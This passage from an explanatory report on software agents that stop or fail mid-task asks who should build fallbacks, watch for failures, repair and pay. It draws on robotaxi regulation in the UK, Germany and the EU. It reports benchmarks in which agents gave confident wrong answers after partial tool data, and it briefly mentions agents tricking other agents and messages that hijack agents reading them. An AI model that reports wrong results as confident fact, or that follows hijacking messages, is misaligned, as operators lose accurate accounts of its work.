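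It is easier to run many trials than to make them independent. Xu's full version recovered in 300 of 300 trials, but these came from only 18 cases. If repeats of a case added no information, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 15% instead of 1%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, because repeats vary the timing and the fault. For the invoice agent, killing the harness 300 times at the same line of code with the same invoice would show little more than doing it once. The trials should vary the amounts, suppliers, timing and the model's wording.

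### Benchmarks that inject faults into agents

Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, then made tools fail in nine ways. They compared each final answer with the known correct one:

| Agent | Confident wrong answer | Correct | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
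| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

None of these models is among the strongest current ones, so the difference between types of failure is more useful than the exact rates. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the system denied permission, only 15.3% did, and 78.1% ended in an admitted failure or no result. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported the total as $32,000 when it was $48,750.

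This suggests another test for the invoice agent, in which the bank's list stops after 100 payments, so invoices 101 to 120 look unpaid. The harness should detect that the list is incomplete and treat those payments as unknown. Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor that combined a stronger model with code to check answers against tool outputs. With this monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

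Iannillo and colleagues based their faults on problem reports from 1,774 public projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. These faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. The test is harsher than ordinary use, because 91% of its faults were permanent and people tend to report faults that persist. It also covers only two models from one family, so better models could still help.

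*ReliabilityBench* (2026), an earlier test, also gives little support to the idea that more reasoning is enough. According to Kaynar and colleagues, agents that reflected on their mistakes handled combined faults less well than simpler agents did.

Recovery is harder to judge when a tool falsely reports success. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected four kinds of false information into 1,191 runs, including a flight change that a tool reported as successful but never made. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. In 17 of these, it saw the evidence before first using the information, and in the other 27 it saw the evidence afterwards. An agent that ignores evidence needs a better model or an independent check, while one that looks too late needs a harness that makes it read the reservation before replying to the customer.

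The tests by Kaynar's and Iannillo's teams grade answers and task quality but don't count duplicated effects. An agent could score well on either and still pay a supplier twice, so these scores can't replace a company's own crash tests.

### Drills and reports from real use

AWS recommends fault-injection exercises every quarter, outside the live system. These test the software but may miss problems with people and permissions, such as an accountant whose bank login has expired. The company can also run an unannounced drill in which it sends one-cent payments between its own accounts, interrupts one, and times how long the accounts desk takes to find the handover record, trace the payment and decide what to do.

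Reports from real use reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but only if the reporting rule covers them. UN Regulation 185 treats a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition as a reportable event. In April 2026, SAE proposed a revised explanation of that item in a paper on UNECE's server. SAE reasoned that the regulation requires no report when a vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur during the manoeuvre. On this reading, a car that makes a controlled stop across a fire station's exit has reached the condition, and this item doesn't require its manufacturer to report the stop.

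SAE has a point that without a definition of an unsafe place, each manufacturer would use its own and nobody could compare the reports. But a record of failed fallbacks would omit many of the stops that blocked San Francisco's streets, because the cars had stopped without crashing. The July 2026 revision helps only when a stop falls short of what the manufacturer described in its safety case.

A bad stop might also count as a performance issue that poses an unreasonable risk. SAE proposed limiting that category to issues that analysis shows are frequent and severe enough to make the risk unreasonable. Under that limit, one badly placed car would rarely qualify. UNECE's draft guidance can't fill the gap because it only explains existing requirements. The United Kingdom's open questions about the regulation include reporting after a stop, and GlobalAutoRegs also lists candidate amendments from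 the European Commission on in-service reporting.

California DMV (2026) requires companies operating driverless cars to include an immobilised vehicle in a quarterly report once they have received notice of it. This avoids a debate about whether the fallback succeeded. The UN could similarly ask where a vehicle stopped, for how long and whether it blocked a lane, and leave the judgement to readers of the report.

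Agent operators should likewise record every early stop, including those that went to plan. Suppose 500 runs stop early in a quarter. Five fail to reach a permitted stopping state, and another 60 reach one but hold up other people's work for more than an hour. A report that counts only failed fallbacks would show a rate of 1%, even though 13% of the stops caused trouble. For each stop, the record should give the planned and actual stopping states, the time until someone noticed, the time to recover, any effects still unknown and who had to wait.

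Each new kind of bad stop should then become a test. *AgentCheck* (2026) lets developers replay a fault on their own agent after a repair to see whether the failure is gone. If an invoice run once crashed and left the ledger locked over a weekend, the company can recreate that crash after every change to the harness and check that the lock expires.

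## Assigning the duty to recover

A crash test can show that the ledger stays locked after a failure, but it doesn't settle who has to fix it. The invoice run involves at least four parties: the software firm that built the agent (the provider), the company that runs it in its business (the operator), the accounts clerk who starts each batch (the user), and the bank whose system moves the money. If payment 121 goes out twice, each can blame another.

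"Responsible" can also refer to any of six duties: *building* a fallback into the agent, *watching* for failures, *responding* to them in time, *repairing* the damage, *paying* for damage that can't be repaired, and *reporting* the failure to people who could prevent the next one. These duties need not fall on the same party. For example, only the bank can trace payment 121, but if it also had to pay for every agent's mistakes, its customers would have little reason to choose careful agents.

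### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same invoice agent and each loses €2,000 a year on average because of lost confirmations, or €2 million in total. Banks serving 60% of the companies accept idempotency keys. With these invented figures, the options compare as follows:

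| Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider adds fixed payment labels and a log of intentions for everyone | €0.2 million | €1.2 million | €1 million |
| Each company adds them for itself, at €5,000 | €5 million | €1.2 million | −€3.8 million |
| A clerk in each company watches every batch | €11.1 million | At most €2 million | −€9.1 million or worse |
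| The remaining banks also accept keys, after the provider's change | €0.5 million | A further €0.8 million | €0.3 million |

Watching is expensive. A batch of 200 invoices takes 67 minutes, so one batch on each of 250 working days takes about 278 hours a year. At €40 an hour, that costs each company €11,100.

The provider clearly should make the change, but it pays none of the €2 million. Without liability or pressure from customers, the change only costs it money. The customers could pay for the change at €200 each, but until something crashes, a buyer can't easily tell whether an agent logs its intentions.

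### The provider and the operator

A provider can fix a design flaw for all its customers at once. Replit, for example, announced a separation of databases across its whole service, which no single customer could have arranged. The provider is often two firms, one that trains the model and another that builds the harness. The harness builder can add a missing log, but only the model's developer can correct an update that makes the model misread one kind of invoice.

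Providers can fairly reply that they don't control how customers use an agent. The software firm doesn't know that invoice 130 is due at 17:00, or that someone gave the agent a bank credential with no spending limit. If it had to pay for every loss caused by how customers use its agents, it would charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, or stop letting its agents move money.

The operator knows these things because it chooses the bank, sets the limits and staffs the accounts desk. It also profits from the work, and outsiders can find it more easily, because a supplier knows which company owes it money but not whose model that company uses. However, the operator usually can't inspect or change the provider's code, and a firm with five employees can't staff a desk all night. Under the test, the provider must therefore build the fallback, while the operator must watch for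 failures and respond to them. The small firm can still meet its duty by running batches only while somebody is at work.

### The user

FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who supervise such systems. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, speaks for drivers and so has an interest in this position. But the effort of watching the invoice batches supports applying it to the clerk who set the task. A watching clerk couldn't prevent much, because a human can't interpret a timeout any better than the agent can.

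The user can easily prevent losses caused by a badly stated task. For a clerk, listing the invoice numbers takes only a few seconds longer than typing "everything due today". The clerk should therefore have to state the task correctly and answer questions about it, but not catch the agent's failures. Someone who asks a consumer service to book a holiday is in a similar position. The provider usually runs such a service itself, so it also has the operator's duties.

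### The owner of the affected service

Only the bank can reliably refuse a repeated request or establish what happened to the first one. Both abilities help every customer, whichever agent they use. The bank can object that it did nothing wrong and would be paying to fix problems caused by other firms' software.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared tools for voiding or undoing agents' actions and a standard way to request this. Banks already void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts, so the proposal would extend existing practice to more services and many more requests. It also suggests new uses. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that an independent monitor may reverse the deal if one agent has tricked the other into breaking its rules. The administrator of a messaging channel could withdraw a message that hijacks every agent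 that reads it.

The businesses that would have to undo the actions may resist. An online shop can't predict demand if customers' agents cancel orders at widely varying rates, and checking each request takes work. The paper suggests governments could step in where the benefits outweigh the burden on businesses, and compares this to the US law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. For harm that nobody can undo, the paper recommends prevention or compensation.

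Easy reversal may also make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company can check each recipient's account number for €1 and finds a mistake once in 500 payments. If a mistake costs €2,000, the check saves an average of €4 per payment. If the bank reverses mistakes at no charge, the company saves €1 by skipping the check, and the bank has to deal with the extra mistakes. The paper proposes insurance terms as a remedy, such as premiums, deductibles and co-payments. A deductible of €600 would work here, because skipping the check would then cost the company an average of €1.20 per payment, more than the €1 it saves.

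The proposal is a research agenda with no working system or measured costs. It leaves open whether an agent should have to prove its reliability before its users can request reversals. Blocking duplicates is a more practical first step because it doesn't require judging who was at fault, and the shop or supplier never receives a duplicate payment or order that it must later reverse.

### Police and fire crews as the first to respond

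When a robotaxi has a problem that its operator can't solve remotely, public services often deal with it. PCWPlus' *Elalszanak az utasok a robotaxikban, sorra riasztják miattuk a mentőket*, a Hungarian summary of a Bloomberg report, says that emergency services received 99 calls about passengers who didn't respond at the end of their trip in the first nine months of Waymo's service in Austin, Texas, or about one every three days. Remote staff often can't tell whether a passenger is asleep, drunk or seriously ill. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a Los Angeles passenger who woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

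If four firefighters spent 20 minutes on each Austin call, the total would be 132 working hours. A large city has enough staff for that, but a crew that is waking a passenger can't leave immediately for a fire.

Police also do work that a taxi driver might once have done. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes how Waymo disabled a car and alerted police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Nothing in the car had failed, but nobody from the company was there to deal with the teenagers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that city agencies and emergency crews were still struggling with the new problems robotaxis create.

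Smith concludes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. He adds that local officials are often among the best informed people in the field but have the least power. There is a case for the public bearing this cost. Cities don't usually bill motorists who fall ill at the wheel, and if robotaxis have fewer serious crashes, they also save crews some work. The 99 calls don't show whether robotaxis save more work than they create. But public services are poorly placed to prevent the calls, since they can't redesign the cabin or hire more staff for the operator, and when the response is free, the company that could reduce the cost doesn't see it.

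Charging for each call would be risky, because an operator might delay a call about a passenger who is having a stroke. A city could instead charge only when the company had not first completed a short list of agreed steps, such as sounding an alarm in the cabin and speaking to the passenger. Texas has taken a broader approach. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state will require licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. California's time limits and fines also put some of the cost back on the operator.

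A software agent's failure can make work for people who never agreed to do it. If an agent leaves an invoice unpaid, for example, a clerk at the supplier may spend an afternoon tracing the money.

### Britain's two regulated companies

Driving law already divides these duties. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives most of them to two kinds of company. An *authorised self-driving entity* has general responsibility for making sure that a vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, this is likely to be the manufacturer or developer in most cases. On journeys without a person in charge on board, a *licensed operator* has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. Both kinds of company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. Financial soundness matters because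 a duty to pay is worth little if the company is insolvent.

The Act protects any user the car may ask to take over. The car must give the user enough time to prepare, and it must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The manufacturer therefore has a duty to build a fallback even if the user isn't paying attention.

If either company breaches a requirement and road users suffer as a result, the government can issue a *redress notice* ordering the company to put things right or pay compensation. The notice can cover "inconvenience or annoyance" as well as loss and damage, so it could apply when a robotaxi blocks a street without hitting anyone. The government can also issue one to the authorised entity when its vehicle commits a traffic offence, unless the operator's breach wholly caused the offence. The entity can therefore still receive a notice if a design fault and a slow operator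 both contributed.

The government may also require police forces and local authorities to report incidents they learn about in their work. This would reveal stops that a company might prefer not to report, but it would also give public services more work without extra funding.

As of June 2026, these parts of the Act were not yet in force, and much of the detail depends on regulations. Carrilho reports that the government aims to implement the Act in 2027.

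### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's law on driverless vehicles, in force since July 2021, divides duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's registered keeper, and a *technical supervisor*. According to the Library of Congress' English summary, *Germany* (2021), the supervisor must be a natural person, who can deactivate the vehicle or approve manoeuvres from outside it. The keeper fills this role or delegates it, and must insure the supervisor against liability.

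The 2021 bill, as the Bundestag printed it, lists four tasks for the supervisor:

- approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, if the data allow a judgement
- deactivate the automated driving as soon as the car signals that this is necessary
- assess the car's signals about its own condition and take any safety measures needed
- contact the passengers immediately when the car goes into its minimal risk condition, and secure the traffic

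Each of these tasks begins with something the car does or signals. If the car doesn't detect its own fault, the list doesn't clearly require the supervisor to discover it. The British operator's responsibility for detecting problems is broader and fits software agents better, because they often report success after a failure.

The detailed ordinance, as published by Germany's justice ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz, also covers what happens after a stop. Before allowing the car to continue, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped and whether the stop was necessary, and document the result. But if the stopped car endangers or obstructs traffic, somebody has to remove it without delay, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the stored data. Similarly, when a stopped software agent holds a shared lock, its operator could save the log, release the lock and investigate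 afterwards.

The ordinance also requires the supervisor to be properly equipped and qualified. The keeper must provide suitable rooms and computer systems, and the supervisor needs an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. People who assist the supervisor must be trained by the manufacturer at least once a year and take a practical test on simulated malfunctions at the end. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry, calls for technical supervision that is workable as services grow. Bitkom's members would bear the cost, but the concern is reasonable because an engineer may not be the best person to calm a frightened passenger.

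The duty to pay for damage is assigned differently. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the vehicle's keeper is liable even without fault, and that a technical defect is normally no excuse. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The supervisor pays only if at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but this is often slow or unsuccessful because software faults are hard to prove and claimants have limited access to the data.

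This arrangement protects victims well, because they don't have to find out whose code failed. It does less to prevent failures, since the manufacturer, who can change the design, may never have to pay. Better access to logs would help more than a different rule about who pays first. Nobody has tested the arrangement at scale, because in April 2026 no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for level 4.

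| Duty | United Kingdom (not yet in force) | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Authorised self-driving entity | Manufacturer |
| Watch | Licensed operator | The vehicle monitors itself, and the supervisor assesses its signals |
| Respond | Licensed operator | Technical supervisor |
| Repair | Whichever company receives a redress notice | Keeper maintains the vehicle, and the supervisor deals with the stop |
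| Pay | Either company, after a redress notice or penalty | Keeper's insurer first, then possibly the manufacturer |
| Report | Both companies, and possibly police and local authorities | Keeper stores data for the authorities, and the manufacturer reports tampering |

### What binds software agents now

Most software agents have no such scheme. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest, but its relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate, stop it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so a provider could face the same circularity that Smith found in the definition of a minimal risk condition. Article 26 requires operators, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Operators must also monitor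 the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents.

These articles would cover a large part of the duties to build, watch, respond and report, but an amendment has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. An agent that pays a company's invoices is in neither category, so these duties would not normally apply to it even after those dates.

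Product liability is changing sooner. The parliament's research service notes that a new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and makes it easier to prove a defect in a technically complex system. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and in May the German version was still a ministry draft. Under the directive, a person could claim for family photographs that a defective agent destroyed. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or data used for professional purposes, so the invoice company could not claim for a double payment.

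Business software contracts commonly cap the provider's liability at the fees from the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses. Suppose a company pays €30,000 a year for its agent, and a faulty update makes the agent pay 200 invoices twice, at an average of €2,000 each. The company has overpaid by €400,000, but the provider owes it at most €30,000. Some cap is reasonable, because the provider can't control the size of its customers' payments, but one this low gives the provider little reason to spend €200,000 on a better design.

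Payment rules mainly protect against fraud. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. If an agent makes the same payment twice, the duplicate will probably count as authorised because the company gave the agent its credential. The company generally can't revoke a payment order once its bank has received it. If the agent enters a wrong account number, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but isn't liable for the loss. A supplier who has been paid twice normally has to return one payment, but the company has to ask for it. Card network rules give more protection by letting a customer dispute a duplicate charge. None of these rules requires a bank to accept idempotency keys.

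### Dividing the duties in the invoice run

With the cheapest-prevention test and the lessons from driving law, the duties could fall as follows:

| Duty | Who should have it | What EU law now requires |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The provider adds labels, a log and stopping states, and the bank accepts the labels | Nothing specific to this agent or to the labels |
| Watch | The company, with alarms that the provider supplies | Only what the contract contains |
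| Respond | A named accountant with authority to decide, and a default when nobody answers | Only what the contract contains |
| Repair | The company leads, the bank traces payments, and suppliers return duplicates | Suppliers must normally return duplicates, and the bank has limited duties to help |
| Pay | The company pays outsiders first, then recovers its loss from the provider if the design was at fault | The company owes its suppliers, but the contract may cap what it can recover |
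| Report | The company tells the provider and affected suppliers, and the provider warns its other customers | No general duty to report a failure of this kind |

Suppliers are better protected than the company. EU law on late payment entitles them to interest and at least €40 for each overdue invoice, and a faulty agent is unlikely to excuse the company. If invoices 122 to 200 were all paid late, the company would owe at least €3,160 before interest. It would then have to recover this from a provider whose contract may exclude indirect losses.

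The reporting gap may do the most damage over time. If the same update causes duplicate payments at 50 companies, each may think it has an isolated problem. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that the operator of one agent can't see the harm that agent does to another, and suggests that affected people, and even other agents, should be able to file incident reports. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make companies less afraid that reporting will hurt their reputation. But existing programmes accept reports only from humans, no mechanism commits governments or industry to respond, and agents could flood such a system with false reports. Smith wants Waymo to go further after its traffic jams by explaining what happened, what it doesn't yet know, and when it has made each repair. An agent provider could publish the same kind of information for its customers.

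The company can close some of these gaps in its contract with the provider. It can require crash-test results before each update, and a warning within a day if any customer's agent duplicates payments. It can also negotiate a different liability cap. If the bank permission covers at most ten payments or €20,000 before an independent check, the provider could accept liability of up to €20,000 for each failure caused by its design. The provider would then know its largest possible loss per failure and could insure against it.

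A contract between the company and the provider doesn't help outsiders. If an agent moving a shop's database leaves thousands of customers unable to log in for a day, the customers lose time and convenience, and courts seldom award compensation for either. In Britain, a regulator can issue a redress notice for that kind of harm on the road, but only after a breach of a requirement or a traffic offence. A similar notice for software agents would first need a legal requirement to provide a fallback, and the AI Act contains no such requirement for agents outside the high-risk categories.
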